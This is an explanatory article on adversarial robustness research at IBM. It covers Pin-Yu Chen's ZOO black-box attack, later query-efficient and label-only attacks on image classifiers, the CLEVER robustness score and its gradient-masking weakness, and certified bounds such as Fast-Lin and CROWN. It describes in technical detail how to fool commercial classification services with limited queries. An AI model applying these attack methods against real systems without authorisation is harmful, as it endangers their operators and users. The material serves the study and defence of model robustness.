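# IBM Research on adversarial robustness: ZOO, CLEVER and the work of Pin-Yu Chen

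## What are adversarial examples, and who studied them at IBM?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research uses images. In an example reproduced in TechTalks' *Robust AI*, adding a little noise to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, although most people cannot tell the two pictures apart. Changes to physical objects can have the same effect. In 2017 researchers put small black and white stickers on stop signs, and computer vision algorithms failed to recognize them.

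Researchers have known of this weakness in neural networks since about 2013. From 2017, Pin-Yu Chen, a scientist at IBM Research, studied it with colleagues at MIT and the University of California, Davis. This research produced ZOO, an attack that needs only a model's outputs, and CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a change is needed to fool a network.

### How large is a change?

A classifier takes an input, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, scores each class, and predicts the one with the highest score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced CLEVER, defines an adversarial example as a changed input that the model classifies differently from the original. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular class, and untargeted if any other class will do. This definition doesn't refer to the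 true label, so an attack could count as successful by correcting a mistake. To prevent this, the experimenters skip images that the model already gets wrong.

The definition also doesn't specify how small the change must be. The size of the change is called the distortion, and it can be measured in several ways. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. If an input has two numbers, and an attacker raises one by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.4, the distortion is 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity.

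The three figures differ much more for real images. An input from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contains 150,528 numbers, according to Weng and colleagues. Adding 0.01 to every one of them gives an l-infinity distortion of 0.01, an l2 distortion of about 3.9 and an l1 distortion of about 1,505. A distortion figure therefore means little without its norm. The norm an attacker minimizes also affects how the changes look, since l1 favours altering few pixels, while l-infinity permits faint changes to all of them.

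All three are proxies for whether the two inputs look alike, which is what people care about. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes what it shows, yet it can change many pixel values. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the best measure of similarity is an open question and may depend on the context.

Once the norm is fixed, an input's minimum distortion for a given model is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. Measures of robustness are meant to determine this number. It depends on both the input and the model, so a network can be robust on one photograph but not on another.

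### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in their access to the model. In the white-box setting, they have its weights and can use backpropagation to compute the gradient, which is how fast each score changes as each pixel changes. They use it to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. In the black-box setting, they can only send the model inputs, called queries, and read its outputs.

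Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, further divide black-box attacks into soft-label and hard-label attacks. In a soft-label attack, the model returns confidence scores along with its prediction. In a hard-label attack, it returns only the top class. Chen and colleagues argue that black-box access is the practical case because most real-world systems do not release their internal configurations. They also set aside a "no-box" case, where the attacker cannot query the target and has to rely on examples made on another model also fooling the target.

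Access affects how hard an adversarial example is to find. It has no effect on whether one exists, or at what distance.

### Why a successful attack proves only half of what one wants

Suppose an attack on an image finds an adversarial example at an l2 distortion of 1.2. The minimum distortion is then at most 1.2, but it could be 1.1 or 0.01, since a better search might have found a closer example. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, which further attacks can lower. Failed attacks, however many, do not establish a distance within which the model is safe.

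A safety guarantee needs a certified lower bound, which is a proven level of distortion below which no adversarial example exists for the given input. This is much harder to establish than an upper bound. A single adversarial example is enough for an upper bound, but a lower bound must hold for every possible input within a certain distance, and there are far too many of those to try.

Weng and colleagues argue that an attack's success rate and the average distortion it needs depend on both the network and the attack, though before CLEVER researchers commonly reported these figures as if they measured the network alone. Their example is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples, give them the correct labels and retrain the network on them. The retrained network may resist the attacks the developers used but still be fooled by a different one. Chen and Liu describe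 the history of such defences as a cat-and-mouse game, in which many that seemed to work failed against attackers who knew how the defence operated.

An attack can fail because of gradient masking, which has little to do with distance. A model with this property has gradients that are useless to an attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. Chen and colleagues give defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own confidence scores, as a typical case. It still failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong white-box attack from 2017 that searches for the smallest change that fools a model.

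### The basic lower bound

The lower bound behind CLEVER follows from the idea that a small change to the input cannot alter a model's prediction if the predicted class scores well above the others and the scores cannot change quickly as the input changes.

Let g(x) be the margin at the input x, that is, the model's score for its predicted class minus its score for a rival class. The prediction beats this rival as long as g stays above zero. Let d be the change that an attacker makes, and let L be the steepest rate at which the margin can change, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. By the definition of L,

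|g(x + d) − g(x)| ≤ L × ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the distortion. The worst that the attacker can do is to spend the whole change on lowering the margin, so

g(x + d) ≥ g(x) − L × ‖d‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖d‖ is smaller than g(x) / L, so no change below that size can put the rival ahead. With more than two classes, the bound is the smallest of these ratios across all rivals.

For L, Weng and colleagues use a local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate within a radius R of the input. They note that a global constant, the steepest rate over all possible inputs, often gives a very loose bound, because a steep slope anywhere in the input space lowers the ratio g(x) / L. Since the local constant does not cover inputs outside the radius, the certified distance is g(x) / L or R, whichever is smaller.

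Weng and colleagues credit this local form to Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko, who had derived a usable formula for networks with a single hidden layer. Weng's group gave a shorter proof and extended the theory to networks built from ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks where the ordinary gradient does not exist.

A small linear model illustrates the bound. Its input is two numbers, a and b, and its margin is 3a + 4b − 1. At the point (1, 0.5), the margin is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere.

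How steep is that? The answer depends on the norm that limits the attacker, and each norm is paired with another, its dual, for measuring the gradient. The l2 norm is its own dual. The gradient (3, 4) has l2 length 5, so the bound is 4/5 = 0.8. An attacker limited in l-infinity may move both numbers at once by the full allowance, so the two slopes add up: the dual of l-infinity is l1, the gradient measures 3 + 4 = 7, and the bound is 4/7, or about 0.57. (In l1 the attacker does best to spend everything on b, the steeper direction, and the bound is 4/4 = 1.)

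These are the true minimum distortions. Lowering a by 0.48 and b by 0.64 is a change of l2 size 0.8 and brings the margin to zero, as does lowering both numbers by 4/7. The scores are then tied, and any further step in the same direction changes the prediction.

The bound is guaranteed to be exact only for linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere. For example, the curved margin 4 − x², with a single input x, is 4 at x = 0 and reaches zero at a distance of 2. Within a radius of 1, the steepest slope is 2. Dividing the margin by that slope gives 2, but the guarantee can't extend past the radius, so it certifies only 1. Within a radius of 2, the steepest slope is 4, and the same division gives 1. The best radius is about 1.41, which certifies a distance of about 1.41. This is still less than the true distance of 2, because the bound is calculated as if the margin fell at its steepest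 rate all the way, but the margin starts out flat.

L is also hard to find for a large network, because it is the largest gradient anywhere in a ball of many thousands of dimensions, and the ball is too big to search exhaustively. CLEVER estimates L from random samples, so Chen and Liu describe the score as an estimate, not a certificate. Later methods such as CROWN prove a bound.

### The people and the laboratory

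Chen completed his PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2016. He was already studying attack and defence as a student, though in another field. *Pin-Yu Chen's Webpage* lists papers from those years on attacks against smart grids and on the resilience of networks that lose their most central nodes.

ZOO and CLEVER were both collaborations between IBM and university researchers. Chen and Huan Zhang contributed equally to ZOO. Zhang, of the University of California, Davis, did the work as an intern at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Their co-authors were Yash Sharma and Jinfeng Yi of IBM and Cho-Jui Hsieh of Davis. CLEVER's joint first authors, Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT and Zhang, were both from outside IBM. Their co-authors were Chen, Dong Su and Yupeng Gao of IBM, Hsieh, Luca Daniel of MIT, and Yi, who had moved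 to Tencent.

IBM and MIT collaborated through the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which they announced on September 7, 2017. The lab partly supported Weng and Daniel's work on CLEVER. TechTalks also credits it with the first black-box paper of 2017. If that means ZOO, the attribution is doubtful, because the paper lists only IBM and Davis as affiliations and its authors posted it in August, before the lab was announced. The lab funded more than 210 projects, which led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, according to *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, a retrospective page by the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. The lab took that new name in April 2026 and added quantum computing to its programme, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026).

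Pin-Yu Chen is a principal research scientist at the Watson center and chief scientist of IBM's AI collaboration with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to his MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab staff profile (*Pin-Yu Chen*, online in June 2026). The profile also links his research to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), one of IBM's open-source libraries. In 2023 he won the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a prize for outstanding young scientists. The citation, printed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the IJCAI2023 award winners* (2023), credits him with turning trust, robustness and safety into "rigorous algorithmic procedures and computable metrics".

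### Robustness as the worst case

"Robustness is about worst-case scenario performance," Chen told TechTalks in 2019. Accuracy is an average over ordinary test images, so a model can score very well and still fail on inputs chosen to fool it. Chen, Su, Zhang and others compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust.

In *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, Chen (2021) divides the field into three main parts and explains them in the language of software engineering. Attack is finding bugs, defence is hardening the model, and verification is certifying that the model withstands attack up to a certain level. On this view, publishing an attack is part of the safety work, although Chen acknowledged to TechTalks that people with bad intentions might also find such techniques useful.

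In the slides, Chen also proposes four levels of robustness. A model at the first level handles ordinary shifts in its data, such as image corruption. At the second, it withstands worst-case changes of one kind, such as those limited by a norm, and at the third, worst-case changes of several kinds together. The fourth is robustness that does not depend on the particular input, which Chen associates with artificial general intelligence. The minimum distortion and its bounds belong to the second level, so even a perfect certificate of this sort would leave much of his scale unaddressed.

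Chen separates these levels from the question of who does the testing. A developer can see everything and should run white-box attacks adapted to the model. An outside inspector may find parts of the system hidden or obscured. The end user can only query the system, which is the level of access ZOO assumes.

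## How does the ZOO attack work without seeing inside the model?

ZOO is short for zeroth-order optimization, which means minimizing a function using only its values. ZOO estimates the model's gradients by sending it pairs of almost identical images and comparing the outputs, so it doesn't need backpropagation. The attacker can then run an ordinary white-box attack with the estimates in place of the true gradients.

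### The earlier method: attack a copy

Before ZOO, black-box attackers mostly worked on a copy of the target model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate the target and used white-box methods to make adversarial examples for the substitute. They then sent these examples to the target, hoping they would transfer, that is, fool the target too.

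The target model labeled the substitute's training data. In a test on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, used the classifier to label them and trained the substitute on the results. They then used the substitute's gradients to shift each image slightly in a direction that changed the substitute's output, added the shifted images to the set and had the classifier label them too. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. The finished substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. The rate rose to 84.24% with a substitute that started from 150 real test images.

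This method needs only labels, and the same substitute can be reused for any number of later attacks. Its weakness is that the adversarial examples must transfer from the substitute to the target. In the MetaMind figures, any wrong label counts as a success, but targeted attacks are harder to transfer because the two networks must have similar boundaries for one particular class. Chen and colleagues add that a substitute for a large ImageNet classifier would itself have to be large, and its training set would require too many queries.

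### Rewriting the objective

ZOO does without the copy. It starts from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the altered image x that minimizes

‖x − x₀‖² + c × f(x)

where x₀ is the original image, the norm is l2, and c sets the balance between the two terms. In a targeted attack, f is the score of the strongest other class minus the score of the target class, and it stops at zero once the target class leads. The sum is therefore small when the change is small and the target class wins.

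Carlini and Wagner calculate f from the logits, the raw scores that a network produces just before it converts them into confidences. A black-box attacker sees only the confidences, F(x), so Chen and colleagues use their logarithms. For a target class t,

f(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of log Fᵢ(x) − log Fₜ(x), 0 ).

Chen and his coauthors explain that a well-trained network often puts nearly all its confidence in one class, and that taking the logarithm reduces this dominance. The logarithm also lets the attack recover the exact difference between two logits. The network computes each confidence by exponentiating a logit and dividing by a total that is the same for every class. Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential, and subtracting one log confidence from another cancels the total. An attacker who receives full, unrounded confidences therefore loses nothing here by not seeing the logits.

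### Two queries for one slope

To find how the loss f changes with one number in the image, ZOO raises that number by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares:

slope ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a change to the i-th number alone. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Chen and colleagues set h = 0.0001. Suppose the loss is 2.4003 with the pixel slightly brighter and 2.3997 with it slightly darker. The difference is 0.0006, and dividing by 0.0002 gives a slope of 3, so the attack should darken the pixel. (The distortion term needs no queries, since the attacker can compute it directly.) The estimates can be rough. Chen and colleagues point out that one well-known white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the sign of each slope.

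A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers. Estimating the slope for each one takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 536,406, and an attack can need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore picks 128 numbers at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, updates those 128 and picks again. ADAM, a standard optimizer, sets the size of each update using running averages of each number's slope and squared slope. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which also uses estimated curvature, but it was generally slower and left larger distortions.

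ZOO needed three more techniques to attack large images. First, it searches for a change of only 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and stretches it to cover the full image, which keeps its original resolution. Because such a coarse change may not fool the model, ZOO can increase its size during the attack to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. At these larger sizes, it also samples important pixels more often, judging importance by how much each region has changed so far. The important regions tend to be near the main object.

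### The 2017 results

Chen and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 900 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. ZOO with ADAM succeeded in 98.9% of the MNIST attacks and 96.8% of the CIFAR-10 attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack through a substitute model succeeded in 26.74% and 5.3%, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the target. ZOO's average distortion was within about 5% of the white-box attack's. However, the two black-box methods had unequal resources, because ZOO used confidence scores and made new queries for every image, while the substitute needed only labels and a few thousand queries in total.

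On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, ZOO's untargeted attack fooled the model on 88.9% of 150 images. The average l2 distortion was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. Each attack ran for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take.

The targeted result on Inception-v3 comes from one photograph of a bagel, which Chen and colleagues chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. The model initially gave "bagel" a confidence of 97.0% and the target label, "grand piano", 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, when "grand piano" had the highest confidence of the 1,000 classes at just over 0.6%. The attack took about 2,200 more rounds without the sampling of important pixels, and without gradual enlargement it had still not succeeded after 20,000 rounds. These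 comparisons use a single image, so they are weak evidence of how much each technique helps on others.

### What this meant for a service

Query limits and fees were a real obstacle to ZOO. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, attacking the bagel image would have cost over $9,300, and a full untargeted run about $900.

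ZOO does not work against a service that returns only labels, because two images that differ by 0.0001 in one number almost always get the same label, which makes the estimated slope zero. Coarsely rounded confidences can have the same effect. Ordinary image files can too, because they store only 256 levels per colour. The smallest possible change is then about 0.004, or 39 times h, so the attacker would have to use larger steps.

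Gradient masking gives less dependable protection. A defence that only breaks backpropagation, for instance by adding a step with no usable derivative, doesn't affect ZOO, which never uses backpropagation. But if the defence makes the outputs nearly flat around the input, ZOO's estimated slopes will be close to zero. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tested this on an MNIST model known to mask its gradients. At an l2 distortion of 2.5, a black-box attack that estimates gradients left the model with 32.4% accuracy, which made it look partly robust. The paper's own attack, which uses no gradients, cut this to 2.4%.

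### Cutting the number of queries

Chen's group soon produced a much cheaper version. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, change all the numbers at once along a random direction u and measure how the loss responds:

estimate = b × ( f(x + βu) − f(x) ) / β × u

where β is a small step and b a scaling factor. One such estimate is poor, but it takes two queries and moves the whole image, whereas ZOO spends 256 queries to move 128 numbers. AutoZOOM uses one direction per step until it first fools the model, then averages several to shrink the distortion.

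Theory suggests that zeroth-order methods need more steps as the number of variables grows, so AutoZOOM also searches for a change in a smaller space. It then expands the change to full size, either by plain resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. The autoencoder helped only a little on ImageNet, averaging 13,525 queries against 14,229 for resizing. Since Tu and colleagues gave ZOO the same resizing, most of the reduction in queries must come from the random directions. The smaller space was still necessary, because the attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries without it. AutoZOOM was faster than ZOO, but its first successes had about three times the distortion.

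Ilyas and colleagues independently used batches of random directions, trying each one forwards and backwards. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its top labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and moved it towards a picture of skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it a dog with a score of 91%.

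Square Attack neither uses nor estimates gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise discards it. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

All the figures below are for Inception-v3.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, run by Tu and colleagues | All confidences | Targeted | 2,226,405 (mean) | 76% |
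| AutoZOOM, with autoencoder | All confidences | Targeted | 13,525 (mean) | 100% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All confidences | Targeted | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its confidence | Targeted | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Targeted | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Square Attack | All confidences | Untargeted | 197 (mean) | 99.7% |

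Square Attack's 197 queries are for an easier task, because any wrong label counts as success and the attack can use a fixed distortion allowance instead of searching for the smallest change. Andriushchenko and colleagues left ZOO out of their comparison because attacks that minimize distortion need many more queries. Their allowance was 0.05 in l-infinity. Changing every pixel value by that much gives an l2 distortion of about 26, while ZOO's averaged 1.20. With an l2 limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 7.1% of images. That average would still have fit within Clarifai's first 2,500 queries, so a query limit based on ZOO would have been far too high.

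### Attacks that need only labels

Hiding the confidences soon stopped working as a defence too. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. It then takes random steps along the boundary between right and wrong labels, gradually moving closer to the original image.

Chen and several of his ZOO co-authors adapted zeroth-order optimization to work with labels alone. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) use binary search to find how far an image must move in a given direction before its label changes. Unlike the label, this distance usually varies smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can estimate the slope of this distance and turn towards directions where the boundary is nearer. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier,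 the attack reached an average l2 distortion of 3.11 after about 237,000 queries, compared with 3.77 after 261,000 for the Boundary Attack. It also fooled models built from decision trees, which have no gradients.

Most of those queries go into the binary searches. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids many of them by testing only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer. The attacker keeps the distance fixed, changes direction slightly and sends one query. If the label is still wrong, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. This cut the query count by a factor of 5 to 10. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), by Jianbo Chen, Jordan and Wainwright at Berkeley, similarly estimates the gradient's direction from labels at the boundary.

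More recent attacks have returned to using substitute models, now to guide the search. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, add one to a label-only search and report about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks*, build directly on the work of Cheng's group. They keep Sign-OPT's one-query test but add momentum, so that each slope estimate is for a point slightly ahead of the current direction. A second version also uses gradients from substitute models. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks. By 2025, the methods still being developed from ZOO were label-only attacks that had replaced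 its pixel-by-pixel estimates.

### Zeroth-order training of language models

The same kind of estimate can train a model if one changes its weights instead of its input. This is useful for fine-tuning large language models because backpropagation takes much more memory than running the model. MeZO, a method that Malladi and colleagues at Princeton published in 2023, shifts all the weights both ways along a random direction, compares the two losses and updates the weights accordingly. It adapts an estimator that James Spall published in 1992, so it is related to ZOO but not really derived from it. Chen also co-authored a 2024 benchmark of zeroth-order methods for fine-tuning language models.

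## Can a network's robustness be measured without attacking it?

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum distortion. CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, estimates a lower bound without running an attack. It divides the margin by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope near the input, so the score's accuracy depends on that estimate.

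### Estimating the steepest slope

To score an input against one target class, CLEVER picks random points in the ball of radius R around the input and uses backpropagation to compute the margin's gradient at each one. The gradient's length in the dual norm is the slope at that point. The steepest slope in the sample may be lower than the steepest in the whole ball by an unknown amount, so Weng and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate the true maximum.

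The theorem they rely on concerns the largest of many independent samples. As the number of samples grows, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of curves. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has an end point a that no value can exceed:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y) / b)^c ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

where G(y) is the probability that the maximum is at most y, b sets the spread and c the shape. The slopes in the ball also have a ceiling, which is the local Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues fit this curve and take a as their estimate.

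CLEVER draws its points in batches and keeps only the largest slope from each. It fits the curve to these maxima, divides the margin by the fitted value of a, and reports the result or R, whichever is smaller. The 2018 experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points and set R to 5, which requires 512,000 gradients per target class. Computing an untargeted score means repeating this for every rival class and keeping the smallest result, which takes about 4.6 million gradients with ten classes and about 511 million with ImageNet's thousand. Weng and colleagues reported untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

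For nearly all the images, a statistical test did not reject the reverse Weibull fit. However, the curve describes only the sampled slopes. If a steep region fills a tiny part of the ball, every sample may miss it, and the estimate of *a* is then too low. Since *a* is the denominator, the score is too high, and the network looks safer than it is.

### Checking the scores against attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distortions from two white-box attacks on 11 networks. If a score is a lower bound, no attack can succeed with a smaller distortion. Most of the average scores were consistent with this. For ResNet-50 with random targets, the average l2 score was 0.299, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a distortion of 0.647. In l-infinity, no score on the three ImageNet networks exceeded an attack's distortion. A 1996 estimator, which measures slopes between pairs of points,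 did far worse. On one MNIST network, it gave an average of 9.9, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 2.4.

The l2 scores were less reliable on individual images. For the target class with the lowest predicted probability, the score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distortion on 4% of ResNet-50 images and 25% of Inception-v3 images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. But the true failure rates may be higher, because the attack may not have found the smallest distortion that works.

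Even the average scores were higher than the distortion the attack needed in 5 of the 33 l2 comparisons with Carlini-Wagner. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the easiest target class, the average score was 0.599, but the attack needed a distortion of only 0.262. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLU, a defence that caps each neuron's output, the average score for the least likely target class was 3.312, and the attack needed 2.349.

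The MNIST failure is the more worrying one because a developer who trusted the CLEVER score would have concluded that adding the cap as a defence had more than doubled the network's robustness. The cap raised the score from 1.257 to 3.312 but left the Carlini-Wagner distortion almost unchanged, moving it from 2.377 to 2.349. A capped neuron has a gradient of zero above its cap, which may explain why the sampled slopes were so small.

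### Goodfellow's staircase

In April 2018, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* turned this weakness into a general objection (Goodfellow, 2018). Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network, rounding each pixel value up to the next of 255 steps. Image files have about that precision anyway, so the network works as before and is just as easy to fool. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never lands on one. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is also zero and the score rises to its cap, R.

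CLEVER's theory covers only functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase doesn't have. Goodfellow gets round this by replacing the jumps with steep ramps. The constant is then finite but very large, and the chance of sampling a ramp can be made as small as one likes by narrowing the ramps. (For an ImageNet photograph they would have to be extremely narrow, since a sample reveals the slope if any one of its 150,528 values falls on a ramp.)

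The same failure can happen by accident. Because computers round numbers, the gradient of a neuron with an S-shaped response can round to zero when the neuron saturates. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score doesn't guarantee robustness.

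CLEVER's developers replied in October with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which describes the method as a white-box tool for a network's own designers, who know what layers it contains. If one layer is a staircase function, they can run it normally when computing the network's output but treat the layer's output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. This works because the two are close. The paper adds that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the network's final step, and that backpropagation doesn't have the rounding problem that ZOO's small differences do.

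They tested the approximate gradient on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet. Reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, which turns its values into coarse steps, lowered the average random-target score from 0.356 to 0.262. JPEG compression, which also blocks gradients, lowered it to 0.278. The masking layers therefore no longer inflated the score. But the approximation measures only the slopes of the network after the masking layer, and CLEVER's theorem doesn't apply to the layer and network combined.

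This reply covers a masking layer that the designer knows about, but CLEVER can still fail without warning. Weng and colleagues make an exception for cases where backpropagation fails, and CLEVER cannot detect them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes networks that learn to mask their gradients during training, without a special layer. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against a simple one-step attack, had 77% accuracy under that attack and 0% under a stronger set of attacks. Gomes did not test CLEVER, though, and found that the loss of such networks rises sharply near the inputs. Steep slopes would tend to lower a CLEVER score, so this kind of masking may not inflate the score. The bounded-ReLU result on MNIST is better evidence that a score can be inflated unintentionally.

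The reply also introduced a second version of CLEVER for smooth networks, which uses the margin's curvature as well as its slope. With b for the slope at the input, a now for the greatest curvature nearby and g for the margin, the bound is

( −b + √(b² + 2ag) ) / a.

For the curved margin 4 − x² at x = 0, the slope is 0, the curvature 2 and the margin 4, so the bound is √16 / 2 = 2. This is the true distance, whereas the bound from the slope alone was at most 1.41. On a CIFAR-10 network the two versions gave similar averages, 0.057 from the slope and 0.051 with curvature for the least likely target. The curvature is also estimated from random samples, so the estimate can miss a steep region too.

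### Two lines around every neuron

A proof has to cover every point in the ball, including points that were never sampled. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, can compute the exact minimum distortion of a ReLU network, but it may take hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons. The problem is NP-complete. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the minimum l1 distortion to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

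Their method, Fast-Lin, therefore computes a certified lower bound that may be well below the true minimum. The paper lists no IBM author, but Chen co-wrote *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Fast-Lin's successor, CROWN.

Both methods test one distortion at a time. Each ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum y and outputs y if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The methods first compute a range for y, from l to u, for inputs within the chosen distortion. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is linear over that range, because it always outputs y or always outputs 0. If the range includes zero, the methods enclose the neuron's output between two straight lines.

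The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To find a lower bound on it, the method replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this step layer by layer gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball has an exact formula. If that minimum is positive, no adversarial example for the target class exists within the chosen distortion. A binary search then finds the largest distortion for which the minimum is positive.

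If a neuron's sum y can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, both methods use the upper line 0.75(y + 1), which joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. Fast-Lin's lower line, 0.75y, is parallel to it. At y = 3 the lower line is at 2.25 while the neuron outputs 3, and at y = −1 it is at −0.75 while the neuron outputs 0. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is 1.5.

CROWN can use any lower line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. It uses a slope of 1 if the range extends at least as far above zero as below, and 0 otherwise. Here the line is y, which matches the ReLU for positive sums and leaves a gap of area 0.5 for negative ones. If the neuron has a weight of 2 in the next sum, its contribution is at least 2y. If the weight is −2, the upper line applies and the contribution is at least −1.5(y + 1).

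On two larger ReLU networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, this choice raised the certified bounds by 19% to 26%, but CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin. CROWN also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid, which it encloses with tangents and chords. It takes about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

### How far the proofs fall short

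The table gives average l-infinity distortions for two MNIST networks, each over 100 images with random targets.

| Method | What it gives | Two layers of 20 neurons | Four layers of 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | Certified lower bound | 0.0309 | 0.00823 |
| CROWN | Certified lower bound | – | 0.00997 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 0.0428 | 0.0793 |
| Reluplex | Exact minimum | 0.0777 | Too slow |
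| Carlini-Wagner | Upper bound | 0.0806 | 0.1303 |

On the small network, Fast-Lin's certified bound was 40% of the true minimum, and CLEVER's average was 55% of it. The attack's result was closest, at 4% too high, but establishing that required an exact solver. On the larger network, the true average lies between 0.00997 and 0.1303, a thirteenfold range.

Most of that gap probably comes from the bound. When the number of 1,024-neuron layers rose from two to four, Fast-Lin's average fell from 0.0308 to 0.0082, while the attack's hardly changed, from 0.1291 to 0.1303. The two lines introduce some slack at every uncertain neuron, which widens the ranges in the next layer, so the slack accumulates with depth. A low certified bound therefore doesn't mean that a network is fragile. In the terms Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) use in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, CROWN is sound,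 because it never certifies a false claim, but incomplete, because it can fail to certify a true one.

Weng and colleagues also developed Fast-Lip, which keeps CLEVER's formula but uses a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant as the denominator. It computes this bound by assuming the worst case for every neuron that might switch on or off. On the four-layer network, it certified robustness only to perturbations of up to 0.00264, a thirtieth of the CLEVER score.

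The certified bounds can still show that a defence works. Adversarial training raised Fast-Lin's average bound on a four-layer network from 0.008 to 0.112, and no stronger attack can invalidate that result.

Fast-Lin and CROWN were designed for fully connected networks, while most image classifiers use convolutions. CNN-Cert, which Akhilan Boopathy, Weng, Chen and colleagues published in late 2018, extended the two-line method to convolutional, pooling and residual layers. It also ran faster because it took advantage of the repeated weights in a convolution.

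### CROWN's descendants
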